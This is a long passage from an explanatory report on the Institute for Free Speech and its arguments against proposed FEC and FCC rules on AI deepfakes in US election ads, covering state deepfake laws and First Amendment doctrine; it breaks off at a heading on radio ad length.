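# The Institute for Free Speech and the regulation of AI deepfakes in elections

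## What is the Institute for Free Speech, and what laws does it oppose?

The Institute for Free Speech is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that opposes most legal limits on political speech in the United States. Bradley Smith founded it in 2005. He is a law professor and former member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. For most of its history, the Institute has fought limits on political money and laws that make donors' names public. More recently, it has used similar arguments against rules on election deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered by software, that show a person saying or doing something they did not.

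AI-generated advertising is now common in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found that campaigns and political committees had spent about $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads by 11 October 2026 (Higginbotham 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). Many uses of AI in ads involve no deceptive impersonation. Thirty-one states have passed laws on election deepfakes, but Congress has passed none. The Institute made its fullest case against regulation when it opposed a proposed rule at the FEC and another at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting.

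### From the FEC to SpeechNow.org

Smith became vice chairman of the FEC in 2003 and chairman in 2004, and resigned in August 2005, according to the Institute for Free Speech's staff page. While in office, he kept a file of letters from citizens struggling with campaign finance rules, most of them without a lawyer. *Our Mission*, the institute's account of its own history, quotes one letter: "I will NEVER be involved with a political campaign again."

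The Institute also traces its founding to *McConnell v. FEC*, a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that it says let Congress ban organisations from even naming a member of Congress in a television ad. The ban was narrower than that. It barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to run broadcast ads naming a federal candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election.

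Smith founded the organisation with Stephen Hoersting, a campaign finance lawyer, according to DeSmog's *Institute for Free Speech*, a critical profile. They called it the Center for Competitive Politics. It took its present name in October 2017, and Virginia, where it is incorporated, recognised the change on 16 October, according to a note in the Institute's *2016 Audit Report* (2018). Neither that note nor the Institute's own history gives a reason for the new name.

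Its best-known case began in 2007, when David Keating, now the Institute's president, founded the group SpeechNow.org so that individuals could pool their money and spend it on ads for or against federal candidates, independently of any campaign. Federal law capped each person's gift to such a group at $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org sued the FEC in February 2008, represented by the Center and the Institute for Justice (2008), a libertarian law firm. Smith argued at the time that the limits protected the political establishment by tying up new groups in red tape.

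The Supreme Court then decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in January 2010. It held that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt that candidate, so the government may not limit it. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that contributions to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either, and it struck down the cap on them. The Center for Public Integrity's *The players who have shaped campaign finance over the decades* traces super PACs, the committees that may raise unlimited sums for independent spending, to this decision. But the court upheld the requirement that these groups register with the FEC and report their donors, which suggests that the same arguments may not defeat AI labeling requirements.

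The Institute also organised amicus briefs (arguments from people outside a case) in support of Citizens United. It took part in *McCutcheon v. FEC*, the 2014 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the cap on how much one donor could give in total to candidates and committees over two years. The Institute says it has had four major wins against donor disclosure laws since 2015.

### People and money

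Keating became president in February 2012, as Lee (2012) announced in *Center for Competitive Politics Names David Keating as its New President*. He came from the Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, and he built a staff of litigators so the organisation no longer had to hire outside counsel for its cases. He was still president in November 2025, when he signed the organisation's latest available tax return. Smith is chairman and teaches at Capital University Law School in Ohio. Alan Gura joined in February 2021 to direct litigation.

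The Institute is small for an organisation with this record in court. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 15 employees, revenue of $3.73 million and expenses of $3.61 million. It spent $2.04 million, more than half of the total, on litigation, $677,000 on communications and $575,000 on research, which includes tracking federal and state bills that could affect political speech.

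Contributions and grants made up $3.02 million of the revenue. The Institute accepts no government funding and says about five percent of its donations come from for-profit corporations and the rest from individuals and foundations. Federal law does not require a charity of this kind to publish its donors' names.

Critics see the Institute as part of a campaign to weaken election law. SourceWatch's *Institute for Free Speech* describes it as promoting deregulated elections, and lists its opposition to the McCain-Feingold Act, the law at issue in *McConnell*, and to the DISCLOSE Act, a bill to make more donors public. DeSmog adds that the Institute has consistently opposed greater donor transparency and that in 2019 it fought H.R. 1, a broad bill on voting access, ethics and campaign finance. The Institute would dispute little of this list, but it and its critics disagree about whether these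 positions protect citizens who want to speak or big donors who want to remain anonymous.

Sources also disagree about its political label. The Institute calls itself nonpartisan, the Center for Public Integrity calls it conservative, and The Fulcrum's *Meet the reformer* describes Keating as one of the leading conservative forces in the debate over money in politics. But the Institute's own page quotes Marc Elias, a prominent Democratic election lawyer, who credits it with a "serious contribution" to how officials, courts and the public see these issues.

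### From campaign finance to deepfakes

The letters in Smith's file explain much of what the Institute later argued about AI. The Institute complained that ordinary people could not tell what campaign finance law required, and gave up on politics rather than risk a mistake. *Our Mission* still advises anyone who wants to criticise a candidate to hire a lawyer first, and calls this "a terrible state of affairs". *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the Institute's filing against the FCC's proposed AI label, repeats the complaint and quotes *Citizens United*, where the Supreme Court held that nobody should have to "retain a campaign finance attorney" before discussing politics. On this view, an AI rule gives a small campaign another definition to guess at and another statement to fit into a short ad.

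Part of the Institute's case against donor disclosure applies less well to AI labels. That case is largely about privacy, since publishing donors' names can expose them to harassment. A label on a fabricated video tells viewers something about the ad and usually exposes nobody. The Institute therefore has to rely on its other objections to AI labels, which are that the required wording is a burden and that the limits of the duty to label are unclear.

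### Prohibitions and disclosure laws

Election deepfake laws take two main forms. Prohibitions ban distributing certain deepfakes, while disclosure laws allow them if they carry a disclaimer, a statement the law requires in the ad.

Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, describes Louisiana's June 2026 disclosure law in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The law requires a clear warning on certain print, online and broadcast ads that use AI to depict a candidate falsely and that urge people to vote for or against someone. If a missing warning damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the person responsible faces a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The law does not cover candidates for federal office, including those running for Congress.

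Maryland has prohibited certain election deepfakes since 1 June 2026, and a label does not by itself make one lawful. However, prosecutors have more to prove. They must show that the accused made, used or spread the deepfake knowingly or recklessly, to produce materially false information, and with an intent such as influencing how someone votes. Prosecutors must also show that the deepfake harmed a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, or that the accused meant it to, though the law leaves "harm" undefined. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

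Other states differ in the details:

- **Timing.** Most states that limit their law to a period before an election use 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Texas uses 30.
- **Who can sue.** In most states the depicted candidate can take the sponsor of the ad to court, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In Maryland only the state can enforce the law.
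- **Exemptions.** Satire, parody and genuine news reporting generally fall outside these laws.

Some states, such as Montana and Virginia, have laws that give people a property-like right in their own face and voice, which a candidate could use to sue over an AI imitation. Wiley Rein also treats these laws as a separate category.

The laws have spread quickly. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 21 states with rules on political deepfakes in January 2025 and 28 by that July. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes even when labelled. Higginbotham's count of 29 October 2026 also totals 31, but with four states that ban certain deepfakes and 27 others that require disclosure. Oregon probably accounts for the difference, because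 MultiState lists it as a fourth prohibition state. The total of 31 includes some laws that courts have blocked.

Supporters of these laws worry most about timing. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such rules, warns in its *Tracker* of a fake released hours before the polls open, too late to debunk. The *Tracker* reports support from both parties in every state that has passed a law. Opposition is less evenly split between the parties. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found only one Democrat who had voted against any of that year's proposals in its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025).

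No federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political ads. General election law still applies to them, including the duty to state who paid for an ad.

### The First Amendment tests

**Strict scrutiny** is the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Courts usually apply it when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a requirement called narrow tailoring. Suppose a state bans every AI-altered image of a candidate in the last month of a campaign. Preventing deception may be a compelling interest, but a court would ask whether a ban on fabricated statements alone, or a prompt public correction, would protect voters as well. According to NCSL's summary of the ruling on a California prohibition, the state had a compelling interest in the integrity of elections,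 but the law failed because it was not narrowly tailored.

Disclosure laws often face an easier test. For campaign disclosure rules such as "paid for by" lines, the Supreme Court has used "exacting scrutiny," which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. A large part of the legal dispute is therefore about whether AI labels should be treated like those lines.

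A law is **vague** when it is so unclear that ordinary people must guess what it forbids. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reviewed a limit on spending "relative to" a clearly identified candidate. It was unclear whether an ad about a senator's vote on taxes would count. The Court cured the vagueness by reading the limit to cover only ads that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat, but still struck it down.

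A law is **overbroad** if it covers a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully forbid. In 2023 the Republican National Committee used AI imagery in an ad depicting an imagined future after Joe Biden's re-election, and labelled the ad as AI-made. A ban on any realistic AI depiction of events that never happened would cover that ad as well as a forged confession. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that a broad definition of AI risks covering ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete, while a narrow one lets a bad actor tell the same lie with another tool.

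**Compelled speech** is speech that the government forces a speaker to make. California's label law requires political committees to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", which WashU Law's *Political Media* quotes from the statute. Committees must include the label even if they would rather use the time for their own message. The law firm Holtzman Vogel notes in *Don't California My Arizona* that the requirement does not apply to individual citizens.

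**Actual malice** means knowledge that a statement is false, or reckless disregard of whether it is. It does not require spite. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about a political advertisement. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that contained several errors, including the number of times the police had arrested King. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for defamation and won $500,000 in the state courts. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public official must prove actual malice, and later extended the rule to other public figures. A candidate who sues for defamation over a deepfake ad has to meet this standard. Prosecutors in Maryland have to meet a similar one under the phrase "knowingly or recklessly."

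## Why did it oppose an FEC rule on deceptive AI ads?

The Institute argued that Congress had never given the FEC power to regulate fake videos of candidates, and that the proposed rule would punish "damaging" content without a clear test of what is damaging. Public Citizen had asked for the rule in 2023. In September 2024, the FEC declined to write it.

### What Public Citizen asked for

Public Citizen had to petition the FEC twice before the agency would consider its request. Its first rulemaking petition (a formal request that an agency write or change a regulation) failed in June 2023, when the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment. Opponents doubted the FEC's authority and objected that Public Citizen had not named the regulation it wanted to change. Its second petition, *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation” Applies*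 (2023), named the regulation.

The dispute is about 52 U.S.C. § 30124, the federal law on fraudulent misrepresentation. Part (a) applies only to federal candidates and their employees and agents, who may not fraudulently claim to speak, write or act for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. Part (b) bars anyone from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money.

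Public Citizen wanted the regulation under part (a) to cover deliberately false AI content about a rival. On its reading, a campaign that posts a fabricated video of its opponent accepting a bribe has fraudulently spoken and acted "for" the opponent, because the video attributes false words and actions to them. The petition excluded parody that neither aims to deceive voters nor does so, and any deepfake with a prominent notice that AI generated it and that the events are fictitious.

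The FEC voted unanimously in August 2023 to seek comments, and received more than 2,000. *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence* (Garr, 2023) gives the deadline as 16 October. The Institute for Free Speech (2024) filed its comment on 31 January, more than three months late, and asked the FEC to accept it because campaigns had used AI in new ways since the deadline. Smith and Eric Wang, a senior fellow at the Institute, signed the comment.

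### Who is speaking in a deepfake?

The Institute reads part (a) as a ban on impersonation. Its example is a campaign that, to hurt a rival, puts out an ad that claims to be from the rival's campaign. For part (b), its example is a "scam PAC" that raises money in a candidate's name and spends it on its own operators. A campaign that openly publishes its own fake video of a rival fits neither description, because it misrepresents what the rival did but doesn't hide who is behind the video.

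The Institute for Free Speech also complained that the petition never identified which part of the statute supported the rule. This complaint is weak because the petition asked the FEC to amend § 110.16(a), the regulation that mirrors part (a), and Public Citizen (2023) had named paragraph (a) in a follow-up comment in October. The Institute was right, though, that the two commissioners' statements attached to the petition as proof of the FEC's authority came from fundraising cases under part (b).

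In the same October comment, Public Citizen had already tried to answer the objection about impersonation. It relied on a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, who wrote that an accurate "paid for by" line normally defeats a claim of misrepresentation because it tells voters who is speaking. Public Citizen agreed that this works for a leaflet. If a leaflet claims that a rival thinks the sun revolves around the earth, voters know the claim comes from the campaign that printed it. But in a deepfake, the rival appears to say it in person. Naming the sponsor does not correct that impression, so the video needs a notice that it is fake.

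This is a good account of how deepfakes mislead people, but the FEC's past cases favour the Institute. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, written when the FEC decided the petition, collects several of them. In 1993 the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. In 2014 it reached the same result for a website attacking a congressional candidate, because nothing on the site suggested that he had made it. But it acted against the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican who ran for Congress in California in 2000. Her campaign had mailed a letter on what looked like the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, with its own disclaimer in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. In each case the FEC asked whether the sender had faked the source.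 None of the cases involved a fabricated recording, so they do not settle the question, but Public Citizen was asking for a real change in how the FEC applied the law.

Other groups thought the FEC could make that change. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), which work on election law and democratic institutions, told the FEC that it already had authority to prohibit fraud in campaign communications. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also urged the FEC to go ahead with rules on both rivals' ads that impersonate candidates and fundraising by third parties, but acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would probably need Congress. Public Citizen conceded that a rule under part (a) could not cover super PACs or other outside groups. Supporters considered even this small rule worth having because candidates' own campaigns had already used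 deepfakes.

### Defamation suits as the alternative

The Institute for Free Speech argued that a fake video of a rival should be handled in court as a defamation case. A statement is defamatory if it is false and harms someone's reputation, and a fabricated video can meet both conditions. The Institute cited a 2014 federal court case in Virginia about images the defendant had altered in Photoshop, and saw no material difference between Photoshop and generative AI. It admitted that actual malice is hard for candidates who sue to prove, but thought that someone who knowingly fabricates a video could still be liable.

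The Institute also conceded that it "does not contend that defamation is protected speech". If the law may punish defamatory deepfakes, the Institute's objection is to having the FEC judge them and to the standard the FEC would apply. It said the FEC had no experience with defamation and would also punish lawful speech.

A lawsuit is unlikely to help a candidate before election day. The Institute said candidates usually respond to a false ad by sending a cease-and-desist letter to the sponsor and the stations, then suing if they are determined enough. It cited two suits that took years. Danny Tarkanian sued over an opponent's claims in a 2004 race for the Nevada state senate and settled for $150,000 in 2009. Janet Palmtag sued the Nebraska Republican Party over mailers from a 2020 legislative race, and in January 2024 the state's Supreme Court sent her case back to a lower court. Letters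 are faster, but federal law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ads, so letters work best against outside groups, which the proposed rule would not have covered.

Public Citizen was also sceptical of counterspeech, the practice of answering false speech with more speech. It argued that a candidate who denies a deepfake is asking voters to trust a self-interested denial over their own eyes and ears.

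But the FEC is slow too. Commissioners were still explaining their decision on Tuchman's letter in April 2004, more than three years after the election. A rule could therefore have helped before an election only by deterring campaigns, which was much of what Public Citizen wanted from it. Deterrence may be quite effective against campaigns that have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them, but it would do less against anonymous accounts, which part (a) would rarely cover anyway.

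### What counts as "damaging"?

The statute already uses the word "damaging." The Institute for Free Speech accepted that the word causes limited trouble there, because a campaign must also impersonate someone to break the law. If the FEC dropped that condition for AI content, an ad's legality would depend much more on whether it was "damaging." The Institute compared the word with another FEC standard, PASO, which covers speech that promotes, attacks, supports or opposes a candidate. It argued that PASO presumably requires explicit language, while a picture can be damaging without any words. The FEC had struggled with PASO for years and never formally defined it. The Institute added that the Supreme Court, in *Buckley* and *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), had rejected tests that depend on how different listeners understand a message.

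The Institute did not mention that the FEC had already explained the word "damaging." In 2002 the FEC wrote that the word refers to communications "intended to suppress votes" for the misrepresented candidate, and the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the notice closing the petition, repeats this. The definition makes the Institute's examples easier to judge, but it does not fully answer the Institute's objection, because it depends on intent and *Wisconsin Right to Life* weighs against tests of intent.

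The Institute's two arguments are also in tension. In a defamation case, a court must decide whether a falsehood lowers someone "in the estimation of the community", which depends on context at least as much as "damaging" does. In a footnote, the Institute itself applied this test to elections, treating the electorate as the community and the loss of voters' support as the harm. If a court can decide that, it is hard to see why the same question is meaningless at the FEC. The better argument is that courts have juries, precedents and the actual malice rule to protect speakers, while the FEC's members are political appointees.

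In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a former federal health official whom many conservatives blamed for COVID-19 restrictions. The Institute said that nothing in the images explicitly attacked Trump, so any damage depended on what viewers thought of Fauci. That is true, but the campaign was competing with Trump for Republican votes and evidently meant the images to hurt him. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) reports a stronger objection from the Republican National Committee, which said that DeSantis's campaign never claimed to speak for Trump.

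We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting the Democratic candidate Dean Phillips, released a chatbot that imitated him and answered voters' questions. The Institute asked whether the chatbot would be "damaging" if it got his positions wrong, or if his campaign found it unhelpful. Part (a) does not apply to an independent super PAC, so the FEC would not have had to answer that question. An unintentional error by a chatbot meant to support the candidate is also not fraud.

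Shortly before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, voters received robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in it. The Institute presented this as a hard case. The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, and Biden was not on the ballot and did not campaign there. The Institute asked how the Commission could "possibly determine" whether the calls damaged Biden if he did not want the contest to take place.

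This case is easier than the Institute suggested. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign for him, which he won, and the calls told them not to vote. That plainly fits the FEC's definition of "damaging". The calls were also impersonation, so even the Institute's own reading of part (a) would cover them if a rival's campaign were responsible. Responsibility is harder to establish. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, had worked for Phillips's campaign but said he acted on his own, and part (a) would apply only if he was acting as the campaign's agent. The status of the primary did matter at Kramer's state trial, where his lawyers argued that it was not a real election. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025.

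### Can the FEC recognise a joke?

The Institute still had concerns despite Public Citizen's exception for parody, and cited two cases in which FEC officials had disagreed about what was a joke. In 2017 the musician Kid Rock published materials that appeared to launch a campaign for the US Senate, but he said they were a parody to promote his concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint that he had failed to register as a candidate, while the FEC's lawyers and one commissioner took the materials at face value. The other case involved two committees whose names spelled out "ASS PAC" and "TROLL". Two commissioners accepted that they were satire. The FEC split 3–3 on its lawyers' recommendation to find a likely violation, and in February 2021 it used its discretion to dismiss the case by 4 votes to 2.

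These cases show that commissioners can disagree about whether the same material is serious. But the commissioners were deciding whether a campaign or committee was genuine. For a deepfake, they would have to decide whether a reasonable viewer would believe that the events took place, which is often easier. The FEC also needs four votes to act, so doubtful cases usually end in dismissal. Even then, a satirist may have had to hire a lawyer and wait years for the result, so the Institute's concern about chilled speech is serious here.

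Public Citizen's other exception, for labelled content, would have spared satirists this uncertainty. The Institute replied that many speakers would refuse to use a label because labels detract from their message. It developed this objection more fully at the FCC.

### The FEC's decision

On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted 5–1 not to write a new regulation (Torchinsky, *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*). It also adopted an interpretive rule, which is guidance that binds neither the public nor the FEC itself. Two Democratic and two Republican commissioners had proposed the text (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024, draft of *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124*).

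The final version, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls § 30124 "technology neutral". The statute applies when someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party, whether by AI, a forged signature or any other means. The FEC did not settle whether a fake video of a rival counts as such a claim, leaving that to be decided case by case.

Both sides could accept this, though it was a defeat for Public Citizen. Its co-president Robert Weissman said in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the draft resolved "a question that was never in doubt". He took some comfort that the main question was still open, and promised to file complaints when suitable examples appeared. Two of the Democratic sponsors called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in their 2024 *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana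 M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, and looked to Congress for more. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the FEC could have done more under existing law. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her statement, it could have explained how to identify misrepresentation and what effect a disclaimer has.

Cooksey's reasons overlap heavily with the Institute's. He wrote that § 30124 covers only false claims of campaign authority, that a fake video of an opponent is closer to defamation, and that the FEC lacked the expertise to regulate AI or decide what counts as parody. In a footnote, he quoted the Institute's comment to support the point that the FEC has no authority over defamation. The quotation doesn't show that the comment changed his vote. He supported his main reading of the statute by citing the Republican National Committee and the law firm Holtzman Vogel, which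 had filed months earlier.

He did not adopt the Institute's argument that "damaging" is too vague, and he cited the 2002 definition that the Institute had left out. He argued that a ban on deceptive AI ads would probably fail strict scrutiny because less restrictive measures, such as disclosure, were available. That argument is hard to reconcile with the petition, which already exempted labelled deepfakes, and with the position of the Institute, which also opposes mandatory labels.

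Cooksey also argued that federal campaigns had made little use of AI and that most of the concerns were theoretical. That reason no longer holds, because AI-generated ads are now common in American campaigns. His argument about the FEC's authority does not depend on how common deepfakes are, and only Congress or a court can change what the agency is allowed to do.

### A case-by-case approach without commissioners

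The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after Cooksey and Dickerson resigned and President Trump removed Weintraub. With fewer than four members, it cannot write rules, open investigations or impose fines. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), citing a CBS News investigation, reported a backlog of 307 enforcement cases in October, about double the figure a year earlier. Section 30124 is still in force, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. But the FEC had promised to judge deepfakes case by case, and it lacked the quorum to do so for most of the 2026 midterm campaign.

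The Institute told the FEC in 2024 that regulating AI in campaigns was a matter for Congress alone. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democratic member of the House asked the FEC for help with the risks of AI in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Later that month other House members introduced a bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), that would require a statement in political ads containing AI-generated images, audio or video.

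The FEC may soon be able to act again. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that on 7 December 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. They would join Broussard and Lindenbaum and bring the FEC to four members. Any new rule on deepfakes would then need all four votes.

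## Why did it oppose an FCC rule requiring AI disclosure in political ads?

The Institute argued that Congress had never given the FCC power to require AI labels and that the FCC's definition of AI content could cover nearly any ad made on a computer. It also objected that another spoken statement would use up too much of a short radio ad. The FCC proposed the rule in July 2024 and never adopted it.

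### What the FCC proposed

The proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) printed on 5 August, would have required radio and television stations to disclose AI-generated content in political ads, without banning any ad. When a station agreed to run a political ad, it would have had to ask the buyer in writing whether the ad contained such content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have had to announce this on air, just before or during the ad, and put a notice in its online political file, the public record that stations keep of political ad sales. The station could have relied on the buyer's answer.

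On radio, someone would have had to read the notice aloud: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Television stations could have shown it as text for at least four seconds instead.

The rule would have covered ads by candidates for federal and state office, and "issue ads", which are paid messages about political questions from anyone else. It would have applied to cable and satellite companies for programming under their own control, but not to the internet, where much of modern campaigning takes place. In early 2026 a convincing AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, appeared in an attack ad on YouTube, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *artificial intelligence in political ads*. The rule would not have applied there.

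The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to seek comments, with Republicans Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington opposed (Bloomberg Law, *AI Use in Political Ads Would Have to Be Divulged*). Carr linked the proposal to a Democratic National Committee effort to change the rules just before an election (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democratic chairwoman, rejected that charge.

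### Did the FCC have the authority?

The Institute for Free Speech filed its comment on 19 September 2024, the same day the FEC declined to write its own rule on deceptive AI ads. Smith and Gary Lawkowski, a senior fellow, signed the comment.

The Institute began with the disclaimers that Congress has enacted. Federal law requires "paid for by" statements and requires candidates to say on air that they approve their ads. It also lists what stations must put in the political file, such as the price of the airtime and the name of the buyer. None of these provisions mentions AI. The Institute applied a common rule of interpretation, under which a law that lists some requirements implies that there are no others. This argument is fairly convincing for the political file, where Congress wrote a detailed list. It is less convincing for on-air announcements, because Congress wrote those requirements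 long before deepfakes existed and may not have considered the question.

The FCC relied mainly on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules "necessary to carry out the provisions" of the Act. The Institute read this section as allowing rules only to implement a duty found elsewhere in the Act. The FCC had pointed to the sections that tell it to license stations in the public interest. The Institute answered that checking political ads for accuracy is not part of that interest.

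The FCC had a precedent that the Institute did not address. It had used section 303(r), along with other general provisions, to adopt rules for on-air contests, reasoning that a station must deal honestly with its audience. But those rules cover a station's own promises, and a candidate's ad is someone else's speech. The FCC also asked the public whether it had the necessary authority, and acknowledged that section 303(r) did not reach cable operators. Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024) reports that Carr said courts would no longer defer to the agency's reading of the Act after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Institute's argument about authority was probably its best one, since the FCC needed a court to accept a broad reading of "public interest" without deferring to the agency.

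Its argument about censorship was weaker. Section 315(a) of the Act forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, even false ones. The Institute inferred that Congress did not want stations or the FCC to judge the truth of political claims. But a station could read the AI notice without judging whether the ad was true, and the ad would still run in full. Public Citizen made this point in its *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* and asked the FCC to confirm formally that neutral labels are not censorship. It wanted that confirmation even if the rule failed, because most state deepfake laws exempt broadcasters for fear of conflict with section 315(a). The section also protects only candidates' ads, so the Institute's argument has little bearing on ads from outside groups.

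### The dispute with the FEC

The Institute also argued that political disclaimers fall under the FEC's authority. It took this point partly from Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, who had written to Rosenworcel on 3 June 2024, before the FCC published its proposal. In the letter (FEC, 2024), he warned that parts of the plan would invade the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and cause confusion weeks before the election. He asked the FCC to delay any rule until after 5 November.

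Both Cooksey and the Institute cited *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 decision written by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington. The Postal Service had tried to apply its own disclaimer requirements to mail that asked for political contributions. The court held that the FEC was the "exclusive administrative arbiter" of such disclaimers.

*Galliano* supports the Institute's argument about ads in federal races, though the disclaimers in that case identified who was asking for money, not how they had made the mailing. It offers much less support on the other ads the proposal covers, because the FEC has no power over elections for governor or state legislature, or over most issue ads. Rosenworcel defended the FCC's plan as a way to close these "gaping loopholes". Cooksey claimed only "parts" of the proposal for the FEC, and he did not speak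 for all of his colleagues. The FEC's Democratic vice chair wrote that June that no single agency covered the whole issue, according to Roberts and Torchinsky (2024), in *FCC Regulation of AI-Generated Political Ads Could Go into Effect This Cycle*.

### What counts as AI-generated?

The FCC defined AI-generated content as any picture, sound recording or video of a person or event that was "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system". It specifically mentioned human-sounding AI voices and human-looking AI actors, but did not limit the definition to them.

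The Institute said that the natural meaning of these words includes anything made or partly edited on a computer, which is nearly every modern ad. It gave several examples:

- A campaign uses computer graphics to make an obvious joke about a politician.
- An editor changes the colour saturation of a photograph, puts a shadow over an opponent's face or blurs the background.
- A candidate uses a photo filter to reduce wrinkles or grey hair.

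The Institute argued that the FCC's definition, applied as written, would require a label on almost every ad, so viewers would learn nothing from it. The Institute accepted that the FCC did not intend this. But if the FCC did not plan to apply the definition as written, advertisers would have to guess which ads needed a label.

The FCC has a partial answer in the word "generated". An editor who darkens a photograph has altered it, but most people would not say that the computer generated it. Many tools, however, now both alter and generate images. Software that blurs a background may also fill in the missing edge of someone's hair, and the FCC did not say how much filling in would count as generating the image. It was too confident in calling the definition "straightforward and simple to apply".

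Even Public Citizen, which strongly supported the rule, thought the definition was ambiguous. It noted that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had labelled images "Made with AI" when someone had used an AI tool to retouch them lightly. After users complained, Meta moved the label for edited images into a menu. Public Citizen proposed limiting the FCC's rule to content that was "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited" by AI. Its examples were content showing people doing or saying things they had not, and content that changed a person's appearance substantially and realistically.

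This version would probably exclude the blurred background and the softened wrinkles. But it has no exception for satire, and "significantly" still requires judgment. It also keeps the phrase "computational technology", so it could cover a fake made by hand in ordinary photo software. The station would then have to announce, falsely, that artificial intelligence had generated it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argued more generally that the proposed notices would probably mislead the public (FIRE, 2024).

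In TV Tech's *FCC’s Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads*, Carr predicted that the uncertainty would lead lawyers to tell clients to put the notice on every political ad to be safe. This seems likely where a label costs little and a mistake could bring a complaint. Advertisers would be less willing to use it if it made voters trust them less.

### "Political matter" and "controversial issue"

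The Institute objected to the rule's definition of an issue ad, which covered messages "relating to any political matter or controversial issue of public importance". It did not object to the definition of a candidate's ad.

Congress uses a similar phrase for the political file, but limits it to a political matter "of national importance" and gives three examples, including federal elections and national legislative issues. The FCC dropped the limit and the examples. The Institute asked whether "political matter" now meant what the FEC regulates, which is fairly narrow, or what the tax authorities count as political activity by charities, which depends on all the facts of a case. It compared "relating to" with "relative to" a candidate, which the Supreme Court had to narrow in *Buckley*. It also said nobody can reliably tell which issues are "controversial", since opinions differ and change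 over time.

The terms were less novel than this suggests. Another FCC rule already requires stations to keep certain records when they broadcast "political matter" or discuss a "controversial issue of public importance". The Institute did not mention that stations already had experience with almost the same wording. But an error under that rule affects a station's records, while an error under the new rule would have determined whether an advertiser's message went out with a government-written notice.

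The Institute also misquoted the FCC's definition, writing "national importance" instead of "public importance". It then asked whether an ad about a state referendum on abortion would count as national. The FCC's wording does not require the issue to be national, so the rule would almost certainly cover such an ad. This makes the rule both broader and clearer than the Institute's question implied.

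### How much of a radio ad would the notice take?

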